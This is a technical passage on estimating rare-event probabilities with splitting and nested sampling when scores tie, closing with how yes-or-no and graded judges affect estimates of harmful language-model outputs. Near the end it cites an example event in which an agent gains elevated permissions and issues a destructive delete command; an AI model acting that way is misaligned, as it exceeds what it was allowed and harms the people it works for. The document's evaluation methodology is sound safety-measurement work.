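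Lowering p0 only partly solves the problem. In the modified five-grade example, p0 = 0.04 would get the level past grade 3, but rule (a) would still record the wrong factors at the earlier grades. A very small p0 also brings back the large sample sizes of crude Monte Carlo, since the population must be large enough to contain the rare samples. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, the score is the sum of n possible losses, each with a probability of 0.001. The total is zero with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the survival ratio at zero is about 0.001n when n is small. Even with a well-chosen p0 of 1/40, the level cannot get past zero until n is about 25. Chan and colleagues found significant errors with that setting while the atom at zero was large, and the errors faded as n grew and the atom shrank.

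Raising p0 can reduce the random error for a continuous score, but it makes stalls more likely when scores are tied. In the original five-grade example, rule (a) at least reaches the target with p0 = 0.1, but with p0 = 0.25 it stalls at grade 1, because only 20% of the outcomes graded 1 or higher are graded above 1.

Walter reports that Reuven Rubinstein, who developed splitting methods for counting problems, noted in 2009 that the equation for the next level may not have a unique solution when the score is discrete. Rubinstein proposed guidelines for choosing levels in that case but concluded that the algorithm could still stop at an intermediate level.

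### Counting the survivors

Rule (b), which counts the samples that pass each level, corrects the factors in the original five-grade example. With "at least" levels, the counted shares tend to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and with "strictly above" levels, they tend to 0.06, 0.04 and 1. Both products are 0.0024, because the product formula holds for any shares.

Rubinstein, Dolgin and Vaisman (2009), in *The Splitting Method for Decision Making*, used such counts on a satisfiability problem that asks for true-or-false values of 75 variables that satisfy 305 logical conditions. The score was the number of conditions satisfied. The number of solutions is the probability that a random assignment satisfies all 305 conditions, multiplied by the 2⁷⁵ possible assignments. In the run they show in detail, with N = 10,000 and a planned share of 0.1, the counted shares ranged from 0.016 to 0.299. Multiplying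 these shares together and by 2⁷⁵ gave about 33,000 solutions, close to the 32,100 from a separate method that counts how many solutions appear in both of two samples. Recording 0.1 at each of the 20 steps would have given about 380.

Counting does not prevent a stall. In the modified example, the level is "at least 3" and every sample already scores at least 3, so the next counted share is 1 and the running product stays at 0.012 from then on. This is better than multiplying by 0.1 every round, as rule (a) does, because 0.012 is a valid estimate of the probability of reaching grade 3. But an analyst who stops at a round limit and reports 0.012 as the probability of grade 4 would overstate it by a factor of 20.

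"Strictly above" levels cannot stall, because each new level removes at least the samples at the atom. Rubinstein and colleagues' run forced the level up in a similar way. Only 9.2% of the samples that satisfied at least 301 conditions satisfied 302 or more, so a plain "at least" quantile would have stayed at 301. The run instead raised the level by one condition at that step and at each later one, while the share of samples that reached the new level fell to 6.7%, 4.1% and finally 1.6%.

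With strict levels, there may be no samples above the atom, which makes the estimate zero. If a share Δ of the outcomes lies above the atom, N independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − Δ)ᴺ. In the modified five-grade example, the second strict level goes straight from "at least 2" to grade 4, which only 1% of the outcomes at that stage reach. With N = 1,000, about ten samples survive and losing all of them is very unlikely, but with N = 100, no sample survives in about 37% of runs.

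The counted estimate can still be right on average, because the nonzero estimates are high enough on average to offset the zeros. In this example, the nonzero estimates average about 0.00095, against a true value of 0.0006. But a single estimate of zero is no more informative than a crude Monte Carlo run that finds no events.

Even without extinction, a small survival ratio makes the estimate at a strict level inaccurate. Walter gives the relative error from one such atom as about 1/√(NΔ), or 32% for N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.01. The ten or so survivors then start all the chains for the next population. If the chains mix slowly, the 1,000 new samples are variations on about ten outcomes, and the next strict level may reduce the variety further.

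Rule (a) with strict levels has the same risk of extinction and also records the wrong factor. In the modified example with N = 1,000, it would still return 0.01, which is now about 17 times too high, because it records a factor of 0.1 whether 4% or 1% of the samples pass.

### Moving one sample at a time

Under rule (c), the algorithm replaces only the lowest sample at each step, and the estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴹ, where M is the total number of moves. The level rises too gradually to jump over an atom, which can happen under rule (a), so every atom below the target affects M.

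The effect is easiest to see for a single walker. When a walker first reaches a score of d or more, it lands exactly on d with probability 1 − Δ and beyond d with probability Δ. What happens next depends on how the algorithm draws the replacement:

- If the new score must be strictly higher, a walker at d leaves in one move. The number of moves it makes from d is therefore 1 with probability 1 − Δ and 0 otherwise, which is a Bernoulli variable with mean 1 − Δ.
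- If the new score must only be at least d, the walker may land on d again, with probability 1 − Δ each time. The number of moves from d is then a geometric variable with mean 1/Δ − 1.

If the scores around d were continuous, a walker would make −log Δ moves on average to get through a stretch with the same survival ratio, Δ, and the formula (1 − 1/N)ᴹ relies on that average. For Δ = 0.2, the average would be 1.6 moves, but the walker actually makes 0.8 on average with strict draws and 4 with "at least" draws.

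Walter's laws combine these counts with the moves from scores that are not atoms, which still follow a Poisson distribution. For one walker,

strict draws: moves = Poisson(−log(p/∏Δ)) + ∑ Bernoulli(1 − Δ)

"at least" draws: moves = Poisson(−log(p/∏Δ)) + ∑ Geometric(Δ)

The product and sums run over all atoms below the target, and the terms are independent. Dividing p by the product of the survival ratios removes the atoms' contribution and leaves the continuous part. If there are no atoms, both laws reduce to the Poisson distribution with mean −log p.

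Walter built on a result in Simonnet's *Combinatorial analysis of the adaptive last particle method* (2016), which was available to him before journal publication. For a score with finitely many values and "at least" draws, Simonnet showed that the number of moves N walkers make from each value has a negative binomial distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of N independent geometric variables. Walter extended this result to scores with infinitely many atoms and added a version for strict draws.

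The laws show where the usual estimator converges. Let m be the average number of moves per walker. With many walkers, M is close to Nm, and (1 − 1/N)ᴺᵐ tends to exp(−m). For "at least" draws,

m = −log p + ∑ log Δ + ∑ (1/Δ − 1)

so the estimate converges to

p × ∏ (1/Δ) exp(1 − 1/Δ)

For strict draws, each atom contributes 1 − Δ instead of 1/Δ − 1, and the limit is

p × ∏ (1/Δ) exp(Δ − 1)

The estimate is always too low with "at least" draws and always too high with strict draws. Both results follow from the inequality log x < x − 1, which holds for every positive x except 1. Setting x = 1/Δ shows that each factor in the limit for "at least" draws is below 1, and setting x = Δ shows that each factor in the limit for strict draws is above 1. Neither limit depends on N, so extra walkers cannot remove the error.

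The error depends much more on the size of the atoms than on their number. When Δ is close to 1, each factor differs from 1 by only about (1 − Δ)²/2. An atom that holds 1% of the remaining outcomes changes the estimate by about 0.005%, and 500 such atoms in a row change it by about 2.5%. A fine-grained score such as a word count may therefore cause little error. But a single atom with Δ = 0.2 multiplies the estimate by 0.09 with "at least" draws or by 2.2 with strict draws.

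In the original five-grade example, grades 0 to 3 are all atoms below the target, with survival ratios of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With "at least" draws, rule (c) converges to 6 × 10⁻⁷, about 4,000 times below the true 0.0024. With strict draws, it converges to 0.045, about 19 times too high. Both errors are larger than those of rule (a) with p0 = 0.1, even though rule (c) has the stronger theory for continuous scores. Under strict draws, a walker can make at most one move per grade, so with four grades below the target the estimate always converges to at least exp(−4), or about 0.018, however rare grade 4 is.

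### Walter's diffusion experiment

Walter checked the laws in a simulation that Simonnet had used earlier. A particle moves at random in two dimensions, starting near a region A, and the task is to estimate the probability that it reaches a distant region B before entering A. The score is the particle's furthest progress towards B before it enters A. This score would normally be continuous, but the simulation advances in large time steps, so many particles enter A without getting further than their starting point. These particles all get the starting point's score, 0.05, which creates a single atom.

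From a million crude Monte Carlo samples, Walter estimated p at 0.068 and the survival ratio at 0.396, so about 60% of the particles tie at the starting score. He then ran the method 10,000 times with 300 walkers, using exact conditional draws so that no error could come from a poor conditional sampler. The laws predict about 710 moves per run with strict draws and 986 with "at least" draws, whereas a continuous score with the same p would need about 807. The histograms of his runs agree with the laws.

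Walter also plotted the estimates from the usual formula, which ignores the atom, and described them as "clearly not consistent". His formulas give the limits. With "at least" draws,

0.068 × (1/0.396) × exp(1 − 1/0.396) ≈ 0.037

and with strict draws,

0.068 × (1/0.396) × exp(0.396 − 1) ≈ 0.094

These two figures are calculated from Walter's formulas, not averages he reports. With 300 walkers, the number of moves that would give the correct answer of 0.068 is about four standard deviations from the theoretical mean number of moves in both versions, so almost no run gets close to 0.068 by luck. Corrected estimators, which use the scores at which moves occur as well as the total number of moves, averaged 0.068 in the same experiment.

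One atom at the start was enough to cause these errors, even though the event was not especially rare. Rule (a) with p0 = 0.1 would have avoided this particular atom, because 39.6% of the particles score above it and the first level would be higher.

### Ties that come from copies

Samples can also tie because the Markov chain repeats the current outcome whenever it rejects a proposal. Chan and colleagues list three reasons why many samples may share the score at a new level: the inputs are discrete, the score gives a whole set of outcomes the same value, or badly chosen settings make the chain reject many proposals in a row. The first two produce true atoms, which no change to the sampler can remove, but better settings can prevent long runs of rejections.

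With poor settings, copied samples can produce what looks like a stall even when the score is continuous. Suppose that N = 1,000, p0 = 0.1 and the chain rejects every proposal. After the first level, the population consists of ten copies each of 100 outcomes. The top 100 samples are then the copies of the best ten outcomes, and refilling the population leaves 100 copies of each. After the third level, all 1,000 samples are copies of the single best outcome, so they have the same score and the level cannot rise.

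The two kinds of tie need different remedies. Smaller proposals or longer chains help with copies but not with atoms. Rubinstein and colleagues remove duplicate samples after each level, which suits their problem because all the assignments above a level are equally probable. But removing samples until no scores were tied would leave only one sample per atom, and the proportions of the remaining samples would no longer estimate probabilities.

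Comparing the outcomes themselves, and not just their scores, usually shows whether a tie comes from an atom or from copying. Different outcomes with the same score suggest an atom. Identical outcomes may be copies, but independent draws can also repeat when very few outcomes lie above the level. In a harder satisfiability problem with 663 conditions and a single solution, Rubinstein and colleagues had 30,600 samples that satisfied at least 661 conditions, but these included only three distinct outcomes.

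The samples in the first population are independent draws, so none are copies. If different outcomes tie there, the score has atoms. In the five-grade example, about 700 of the first 1,000 samples score 0, so the problem is obvious before the run sets its first level. But a score can be continuous over most of its range and have an atom only near the target, for instance because the scoring program caps high values just below q. The first population may then contain no ties, so the analyst has to check again at every level.

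## Estimators that stay correct with ties

The probability p of the target event is still the product of the shares that pass each level, even when many samples tie. Some repairs measure the share that gets past each atom, and others change the score so that it has no atoms. When the score is continuous, most repairs reduce exactly or nearly to the usual estimator, so an analyst can use them without knowing whether the score has atoms.

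### Counting how often each score repeats

Under rule (c), which moves the lowest sample one at a time, the usual estimate depends only on the total number of moves. Walter also keeps the score from which each move started. Sorting these scores puts equal values next to each other in runs. The scores 0.5, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 and 3.7, for instance, form runs of length 1, 3 and 1. With "at least" draws and N walkers, his estimate multiplies one factor per run, where r is the length of the run:

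estimate = ∏ (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r)

A score that occurs once contributes the usual factor 1 − 1/N. An atom d contributes an estimate of its survival ratio Δ. Every walker that reaches d or beyond keeps drawing until it gets a score above d, and each draw succeeds with probability Δ. Together, the N walkers have N successes and r failures.

If the N walkers make r moves from d in total, the obvious estimate of Δ is N/(N + r), which is slightly too high on average because every walker stops on a success. Walter instead uses (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r), which is unbiased. Any given walker skips d altogether with probability Δ. For a given r, every way of dividing the moves among the walkers is equally probable, and a fraction (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r) of the ways leave that walker with none. The average of this fraction over all values of r is therefore exactly Δ. Walter also proves that no other unbiased estimator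 based on these counts has a smaller variance.

In the original five-grade example, where the survival ratios are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, 1,000 walkers make about 2,333 moves from grade 0 and 4,000 from each of grades 1 to 3. The factor is 999/3,332 for grade 0 and 999/4,999 for each of the other three grades. The product of the four factors is about 0.0024, which is the true value. The usual formula gives 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the same moves.

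For a score with no continuous part, the squared relative error is at most about k/N, where k is the number of atoms below the target. With four atoms below the target and N = 1,000, the relative error is at most about 6.3%, however rare the target event is. A rarer event takes more calls, because a walker makes 1/Δ − 1 moves from an atom on average.

### Counting every sample removed at a level

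With strict draws, a walker leaves an atom in a single move, so r is simply the number of walkers that landed there. Walter's estimate is then

estimate = ∏ (1 − r/N)

In the five-grade example, about 700 of the 1,000 walkers land on grade 0 at the first step, and about 800 land on the lowest remaining grade at each of the next three steps, so the factors are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If all N walkers land on the same atom, the factor is zero and the run ends in extinction.

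*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* describes a more general algorithm, which gives Walter's factor when k = 1. The analyst chooses k, and the level is the k-th lowest score in the population. If K samples score at or below that level, the algorithm removes all K and multiplies the estimate by (N − K)/N. Ties can make K larger than k. If an implementation then removes only k samples, or multiplies by (N − k)/N, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

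The unbiasedness proof covers a process that moves in discrete steps, where a path's score is the highest point it reaches. To replace a removed path, the algorithm copies a surviving path up to its first step strictly above the level, then simulates the rest independently. This step can create ties by itself, because if the copied part ends at the parent's highest point and the newly simulated part never gets higher, the parent and the copy have the same score.

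The theorem holds for any number of samples and any choice of score. The earlier theorem of Bréhier and colleagues required exact draws from the distribution above each level, but here it is enough to simulate the rest of the path. Since every score gives the same average, an analyst can check an estimate by repeating it with a different score. If the two averages disagree, it is usually because one score produces a few very large estimates and the analyst has not done enough runs to see them.

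Nested sampling, a method from Bayesian statistics, has a version of the same problem. It averages a likelihood, which measures how well each set of parameters explains some data, over a prior distribution of the parameters. It works like rule (c), with the likelihood as the score. Each step replaces the lowest-scoring sample with a higher-scoring one and multiplies the estimated remaining share of the prior by exp(−1/N). Schneider and Wacker (2020), in *Nested Sampling And Likelihood Plateaus*, prove that the reasoning behind this factor fails when the likelihood has a plateau (a flat region with positive probability), which is an atom of the score.

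In *Nested sampling with plateaus*, Fowlie, Handley and Su (2020) calculate the size of the error. If a share f of the prior lies on a plateau at likelihood zero, the result is too high by a factor of exp(−f)/(1 − f). Walter's laws give the same factor for strict draws, with f = 1 − Δ. For f = 2/3 the factor is 1.54, close to an error that Schneider and Wacker had found numerically.

Fowlie and colleagues' repair removes the samples on a plateau one by one and replaces none of them until the plateau is empty. Each removal shrinks the remaining share according to the number of samples still present, so removing q samples gives

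N/(N + 1) × (N − 1)/N × … = 1 − q/(N + 1)

This factor is almost the same as Walter's, 1 − q/N, and differs noticeably only when nearly all the samples are on the plateau. If every sample is on the plateau, Walter's factor is zero and this one is 1/(N + 1), although no sample has scored above the plateau. Zero is safer for a rare-event estimate because it makes clear that the run failed, whereas 1/(N + 1) could be mistaken for a measurement.

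In 1,000 test runs with 500 samples each and a plateau covering two-thirds of the prior, the corrected results centred on the exact answer. The correction also works on the stored output of existing programs that use strict draws. Only two of the seven programs that Fowlie and colleagues compared in 2020 handled plateaus on their own.

Before the run begins, Schneider and Wacker draw an initial sample and use the share that falls on the plateau to estimate its probability. They then apply ordinary nested sampling to the rest. Walter notes that Simonnet had proposed nearly the same method for a splitting run with a single atom at the start. If the initial sample is too small to include any points from an atom, that atom needs one of the other methods.

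### Breaking ties at random

The two nested sampling programs that handled plateaus themselves broke ties at random, as John Skilling, who devised nested sampling, had proposed. The analyst gives each sample a label, an independent random number between 0 and 1, and ranks samples by score, then by label. Skilling's version adds a tiny multiple of the label to the likelihood. When grades are a whole number apart, adding the label itself works equally well.

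The combined score has no atoms and the target event is unchanged, so the standard estimators are consistent again. In the modified five-grade example, where p is 0.0006, rule (a) with p0 = 0.1 stalled at grade 3. With labels, its levels settle near 1.83, 3.18 and 3.96, and about 60% of the last population has grade 4, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.6 = 0.0006.

The label has to stay with its sample, and the conditional sampler has to draw the outcome and label together. Skilling also suggested making the label reproducible by computing it from the outcome with a hash function. Fowlie and colleagues cite an objection from Iain Murray's 2007 thesis that two samples can be identical when outcomes are discrete, in which case they get the same hash and remain tied.

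The labels don't indicate which outcomes are close to a higher grade. At level 3.96 in the example, only about one in 12 draws from "grade 3 or higher" passes, and most of the failures are grade 3 outcomes whose labels are too low. Random tie-breaking therefore corrects the estimate but doesn't make grade 4 easier to find.

Schneider and Wacker compared tie-breaking with their own method, which splits off plateaus, on a five-dimensional problem in which about 19% of the prior lay on a plateau. Both methods converged to the exact answer, but theirs needed fewer likelihood evaluations for the same accuracy. Tie-breaking worked better with small random perturbations than with larger ones, which can reverse the order of two samples that were not tied. However, the plateau was at the highest likelihood, where an atom does no harm in a rare-event problem, so the comparison gives little evidence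 about getting past an atom at a lower likelihood.

Walter's third estimator brings labels into rule (c) with "at least" draws. When a walker at an atom draws the same score again, the move counts only if the new label is higher than every label the walker has had at that atom. The j-th draw at the atom has the highest label so far with probability 1/j, and a walker makes at least j draws there with probability (1 − Δ)ʲ. The average number of counted moves is therefore

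(1 − Δ) + (1 − Δ)²/2 + (1 − Δ)³/3 + … = −log Δ

This is the number of moves it would take to cross a continuous stretch with the same survival ratio. The total number of counted moves M is again Poisson with mean −N log p, so the formula (1 − 1/N)ᴹ and its confidence interval are valid regardless of which atoms the score has.

Walter's printed pseudocode compares each label with the one from the previous draw instead of the highest so far. Implemented as printed, it would count too many moves, averaging 2.4 instead of 1.6 at an atom with Δ = 0.2. His own program presumably made the right comparison, because its estimates in the diffusion experiment were correct on average.

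### Error and number of calls

Walter's three estimators are all unbiased if the conditional draws are exact, but they differ in their error and in how many moves they need. At one atom, each has a squared relative error of roughly c/N. The table gives c, the average number of moves per walker, and the totals for the original five-grade example with N = 1,000.

| Estimator | Squared relative error × N, one atom | Moves per walker, one atom | Relative error, five grades | Moves, five grades |
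|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At least" draws, runs counted | 1 − Δ | 1/Δ − 1 | 5.6% | 14,300 |
| "At least" draws with labels | −log Δ | 1/Δ − 1 | 7.8% | 14,300 |
| Strict draws, runs counted | 1/Δ − 1 | 1 − Δ | 12.0% | 3,100 |

The five-grade figures follow from Walter's formulas and exclude the 1,000 initial draws. Crude Monte Carlo would have a relative error of about 17% with the 15,300 calls that the "at least" versions use, and about 32% with the 4,100 calls that the strict version uses.

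Of the estimators in the first and last rows, one has lower error and the other takes less computation. If a strict draw takes no more computation than an "at least" draw, the two are almost equally efficient. An analyst using strict draws could run about 4,600 walkers with the same 14,300 moves, plus the extra initial draws, and get the same 5.6% error.

However, strict draws often take more computation. If the only way to get a score above d is to draw scores of at least d and reject the ties, both versions need the same number of underlying draws. In that case, the other estimator is more accurate because it uses the number of rejected ties, which the strict version ignores.

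The labelled version always has a larger error than counting runs with the same draws, but its distribution is known, which gives a confidence interval from one simulation. Both estimates can come from the same simulation, so an analyst can report the more accurate one and still have the Poisson interval. Walter recommends the labelled version as a good compromise.

In his diffusion experiment, the variance was 5.18 × 10⁻⁵ for strict draws and 4.21 × 10⁻⁵ for the labelled version, close to the formulas' predictions of 5.09 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.16 × 10⁻⁵. These variances correspond to relative errors of about 10.6% and 9.5%.

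### Walter's satisfiability experiment

Walter's harder test is a satisfiability problem of the kind that Rubinstein and colleagues used, with 75 variables and 325 conditions. The reference probability of satisfying them all is 5.977 × 10⁻²⁰, which corresponds to about 2,258 solutions. Every score is an atom, meaning a value with positive probability, and the walkers passed through about 66 of them on the way to the target.

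He ran each estimator 100 times with 1,000 walkers. Counting runs with "at least" draws had a relative error of about 18%, below his bound of 26% for 66 atoms. The Poisson theory predicts about 21% for the labelled version. The strict estimator varied much more because some survival ratios were near 0.01.

The experiment also included smoothed splitting, which Cérou, Guyader, Rubinstein and Vaisman published in 2011. This method replaces the discrete score with a continuous one that reaches the target with the same probability, then applies ordinary splitting. Walter gave it 8,000 samples per level, or about 176,000 in total, slightly more than the "at least" walkers' 170,000. Its relative error should have been 11.7%, the lowest of the four, but was 33%.

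Walter attributes the gap to the conditional sampler. His theoretical figure assumes independent draws above each level, which the Markov chain did not produce. This affected the walkers less, because his program kept every sample it generated and started each new chain from a randomly chosen sample that scored high enough. At an atom, every failed attempt to reach a higher score added another possible starting point.

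The comparison therefore tests the stored samples as well as the estimators, and smoothed splitting might have done better with a similar store. Walter also generated the strict and "at least" walks in the same run so that the strict walk would not run short of starting points. The strict estimator would probably have done worse on its own.

The result is still a reason to be cautious about smoothing, because a continuous score can make the conditional draws harder. A new continuous score also has to be designed for each problem. Chan and colleagues cite one for network connectivity that uses an artificial random walk to replace "connected" or "not connected" with a continuous value.

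### Adapting the level and the sample size

Chan and colleagues keep the large steps of subset simulation and change how the algorithm sets a level. Their method, adaptive effort subset simulation, starts from a planned sample size N₀ and level probability p0, and goes through these steps at each level:

1. Rank the samples and propose the level "at least the Np0-th highest score", with N = N₀.
2. If that score is also the lowest in the population, the proposed level would remove nothing, so use "strictly above" it instead.
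3. Count the survivors. If there are fewer than a set minimum, extend the Markov chains until there are enough.
4. Record the number of survivors divided by the number of samples, including any added in step 3.

The minimum is usually between 0.5 and 0.8 times N₀p0. Step 2 prevents a stall, and step 3 guards against the extinction that strict levels can cause. The recorded share comes from a count, as under rule (b), so the planned p0 no longer affects the answer directly.

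In the modified five-grade example with N₀ = 1,000 and a minimum of 80 survivors, the first three levels are "at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3", with recorded shares near 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The next level would be "at least 3" again, so the algorithm switches to "strictly above 3". About 50 samples pass, which is below the minimum, so the algorithm extends the population to about 1,600, of which 80 pass. The last recorded share is therefore 0.05, and the product of the four shares is about 0.0006.

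The method worked on both seven-score tests in which standard subset simulation had failed. In the test where the standard estimates were far too low, its estimates averaged 3.5% too high, with a relative error of 38% from about 6,000 calls. Crude Monte Carlo with as many calls would have a relative error of about 409%. In the test where the standard algorithm looped endlessly, the method's estimates averaged 2.4% too high, with a relative error of 24%. It used about 45,000 calls in that test, mostly to find the 50 outcomes it needed above the largest atom.

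Over 1,000 runs, both averages were about three standard errors above the true value, so the bias is probably real. One likely cause is that the algorithm keeps sampling until it has enough survivors, which favours high counts, as N/(N + r) does. The bias is small compared with the random error of a single run.

The main application is network reliability. The power grid example is a standard benchmark with 39 nodes and 46 lines. The grid counts as failed when its efficiency falls below 30% of the intact grid's. Each node fails at random with a probability of at most 1%, and the resulting overloads can bring down other parts. Standard subset simulation cannot handle the large atoms in this score. Over 200 runs, the adaptive method averaged 9,507 calls per run, with a relative error of 34%. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 174,000 calls and about 14 times as much computing time for the same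 accuracy.

Chan and colleagues report a bias of 0.9% for the grid, but they measured it against a single crude Monte Carlo run of a million samples. Their figures imply a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the run had about 50 failures and a relative error of about 14%. The agreement is reassuring, but the run is too imprecise to show that the bias is as small as 1%.

How much the method reduces the number of calls depends on how the probability is spread over the atoms. In one example, a system fails if at least four of its 25 components fail, each with probability 0.001, so p is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. The method reached a relative error of 15% with 82,300 calls, where crude Monte Carlo would need 3.6 billion. The number of failed components gives the algorithm several intermediate levels. In the example with n possible losses, by contrast, nearly every outcome scores zero when n is 1. The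 algorithm then needs about 50,000 draws to find 50 nonzero scores, and does no better than crude Monte Carlo. For larger n, it needed only about 4,000 calls.

### Fixing the levels in advance

When the grades are known, the analyst can use them as levels. *Sampling Conditionally on a Rare Event via Generalized Splitting* (Botev and L'Ecuyer, 2019) describes a method that does this with independent trials, each starting from one random outcome. If the outcome reaches the first level, a Markov chain takes s steps from it without falling below that level. Each step that reaches the second level starts another chain of s steps, and so on. If there are τ levels, counting the target as the last, and M outcomes reach the target, the trial's estimate is M/s^(τ−1).

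For the original five-grade example, levels at grades 1 to 4 and s = 5 give the estimate M/125. Because the average of M is 125 × 0.0024 = 0.3, many trials end with M = 0, and the analyst has to average over a large number of trials. That average must include the trials with M = 0, because leaving them out makes the estimate too high.

The estimate is unbiased, as with other splitting methods that use preset levels, as long as the Markov chain preserves the distribution above each level. A chain that moves slowly makes the estimates vary more across trials but doesn't change their average.

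The outcomes that reach the target are less reliable as examples of how the event happens. An outcome chosen at random from them does not exactly follow the distribution of the rare event, because trials with many successes produce related outcomes. Botev and L'Ecuyer prove that this discrepancy shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of non-empty trials.

### What the conditional sampler has to do

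All these repairs depend on the conditional sampler, which Walter calls the only requirement of his estimators and the crucial point. With a poor sampler, even the estimator that counts runs can converge to the wrong number. Suppose each chain starts from the walker's own outcome and returns it unchanged nine times out of ten. A walker at an atom with Δ = 0.2 then makes ten times as many moves before it leaves. The average number of moves from the atom rises from 4 to 40, and the estimated survival ratio falls from 0.2 to about 0.024. Adding walkers does not help, because each has the same problem. Starting each chain from a random member of a stored population, as Walter did in the satisfiability experiment, largely avoids this error.

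Random tie-breaking can cause problems for samplers that adapt to the current population. Fowlie and colleagues give the example of MultiNest, a nested sampling program that draws new samples from ellipsoids around the existing ones. MultiNest shrinks the ellipsoids as the run progresses, but the region it should sample from does not shrink while the run works through the labels on a plateau. The ellipsoids may then cover only part of the plateau and miss outcomes with higher scores. Fowlie and colleagues suggest treating the label as one more parameter, so that the ellipsoids can shrink in that direction alone.

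Even a sampler built for discrete outcomes can also perform poorly. Chan and colleagues' sampler draws proposals from the original distribution, excluding every outcome that the run has already discarded. In the example where four components must fail, it accepts every proposal at the last level when there are 25 components, but only about 0.2% when there are 100. The relative error rises from 15% to 34%, even though the event is about 300 times more probable in the larger system.

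The hardest case is a very large atom with a tiny set of higher-scoring outcomes. If no sample has landed above the atom, the tied samples don't show where the higher scores are, or whether any exist. Fowlie and colleagues say that every variant of nested sampling they know of would fail in this case. Splitting would fail too, because a better estimator can only correct the probability assigned to samples that the run has found.

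## What yes-or-no, graded and thresholded judges do to the method

Whether ties spoil an estimate of harmful outputs depends on how the judge's scores divide up the probability below the target. If only k score values lie below the target, each is an atom, and their survival ratios multiply to the probability of the target event:

p = Δ₁ × Δ₂ × … × Δₖ

Splitting works well when p breaks into several moderate factors. A yes-or-no judge leaves only one factor, which is p itself.

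### A yes-or-no judge

Suppose a judge scores harmful outputs 1 and all others 0, with p = 10⁻⁴, N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1. The 100th highest score in the first population is 0. If the first level accepts scores of at least 0, it accepts every output, so the run stalls at once.

If the level is defined as "strictly above", it becomes "above 0", which is already the target event. About 90% of runs have no harmful output in the first population and end in extinction. In the other 10%, rule (a) assigns the level a probability of 0.1 and refills the population with harmful outputs. The final estimate is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is 1,000 times too high. As N grows, the estimate under rule (a) converges to 0.1 for every p below 0.1.

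Rule (c), which moves one sample at a time, does no better with its usual formula. With strict draws, its estimate converges to exp(p − 1), which is about 0.37 for any rare event. With "at least" draws, the estimate converges to exp(1 − 1/p), which for p = 10⁻⁴ starts with more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point.

Walter's corrected estimators do converge to p, but they save no work. In the "at least" version, a walker at 0 draws a new output with a score of at least 0. Since every output qualifies, this is an ordinary independent draw, and the walker repeats it until it gets a harmful output. Together, the N walkers sample until they have N harmful outputs, which takes N/p calls on average. The squared relative error is about (1 − p)/N. Crude Monte Carlo with N/p calls finds about N harmful outputs and has the same error:

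(1 − p)/((N/p) × p) = (1 − p)/N

For N = 100 and p = 10⁻⁴, sampling until 100 hits and crude Monte Carlo both need about a million calls for a relative error of 10%. The one practical difference is that sampling until 100 hits fixes the relative error in advance but not the number of calls, while crude Monte Carlo fixes the number of calls but not the error. In the strict version, the estimate is the harmful fraction of the first N outputs, which is exactly the crude Monte Carlo estimate.

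With random tie-breaking, the levels are near 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, about a tenth of the last population is harmful, and rule (a) gives 0.1³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴. The estimator is consistent, but its levels only sort harmless outputs by their random numbers. A new draw passes the level at 0.999 if it is harmful or if its random number is above 0.999, so an exact conditional draw takes about 1,000 attempts. Filling all the populations this way takes about a million calls and gives a relative error of about 19%, nearly twice that of crude Monte Carlo with the same number of calls.

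A Markov chain with the usual 900 calls per level would score only about 3,700 outputs by that stage. If the chain proposes outputs no more likely to be harmful than ordinary ones, 69% of runs will have found no harmful output. The chain can still redraw the labels, so the level keeps rising towards 1, and the estimate falls by a factor of ten with each rise. The estimate then keeps falling indefinitely instead of stalling, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that the event is extremely rare.

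### Why the ideal score is out of reach

A yes-or-no judge does not rank harmless outputs, and it gives no informative score to partial ones. Yang and colleagues point out that the verdict can always be used as the score, but that a search also needs informative values for partial outputs and for finished outputs in which the event did not occur.

The ideal score g, the probability that the event will occur given the text so far, satisfies

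g(text) = ∑ P(next token | text) × g(text + next token)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and g is 1 or 0 for a finished output. The calculation has to work backwards from the finished outputs, and its last step gives p, the unknown probability. Even with the ideal score in hand, an algorithm would have to split on partial outputs, or on the highest value of g along the way, because on finished outputs g is just the yes-or-no verdict again.

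The same difficulty arises in physics. In Walter's diffusion example, the ideal score is the committor, the probability that a particle will reach region B before region A from its current position. The committor is often too hard to compute, so physicists use a stand-in such as the distance covered towards B. A poor stand-in makes unbiased splitting estimates vary more but doesn't change their average.

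According to Yang and colleagues, when a learned score also defines the event, its cut-off must separate harmful from harmless outputs exactly, and its lower values must guide the search. Splitting does not require the learned score to have an exact cut-off. The analyst can use the judge to classify outputs as harmful, score every harmful output above every harmless one, and use the learned score only to rank the harmless ones. Errors in the learned score then affect the efficiency of the run but not the definition of the event.

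An analyst can also add levels by asking more yes-or-no questions. Yang and colleagues describe an event in which an agent gains elevated permissions and issues a destructive delete command. They suggest using one necessary condition, that the agent issues the command, as a search signal for their importance sampling method. In splitting, the same condition could serve as an intermediate grade. Suppose 1% of runs issue the command and 1% of those also have the permissions. Walter's "at least" estimator would then need about 39,000 calls for a 10% error, compared with a million when the judge reports only the full event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* takes its levels from the model's continuous internal activations, although its event is the yes-or-no appearance of a target token.

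### A test for graded judges

An "at least" run stalls at an atom whose survival ratio is below p0, so a graded judge must have a survival ratio above p0 at every grade below the target. Some margin is necessary because, with N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1, a ratio of 0.12 still keeps the level from rising in about 2% of rounds.

Some scales can be ruled out without collecting data. The k ratios multiply to p, so they can all exceed p0 only if p is greater than p0ᵏ. A scale with few grades below the target therefore cannot pass the test for very rare events.

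*XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025), for example, grades responses to prompts about extremism on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 4 (operational help, such as attack planning). *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tool for measuring a chosen behaviour over many generated scenarios. The tool's judge grades each conversation from 1 to 10, and the reported rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

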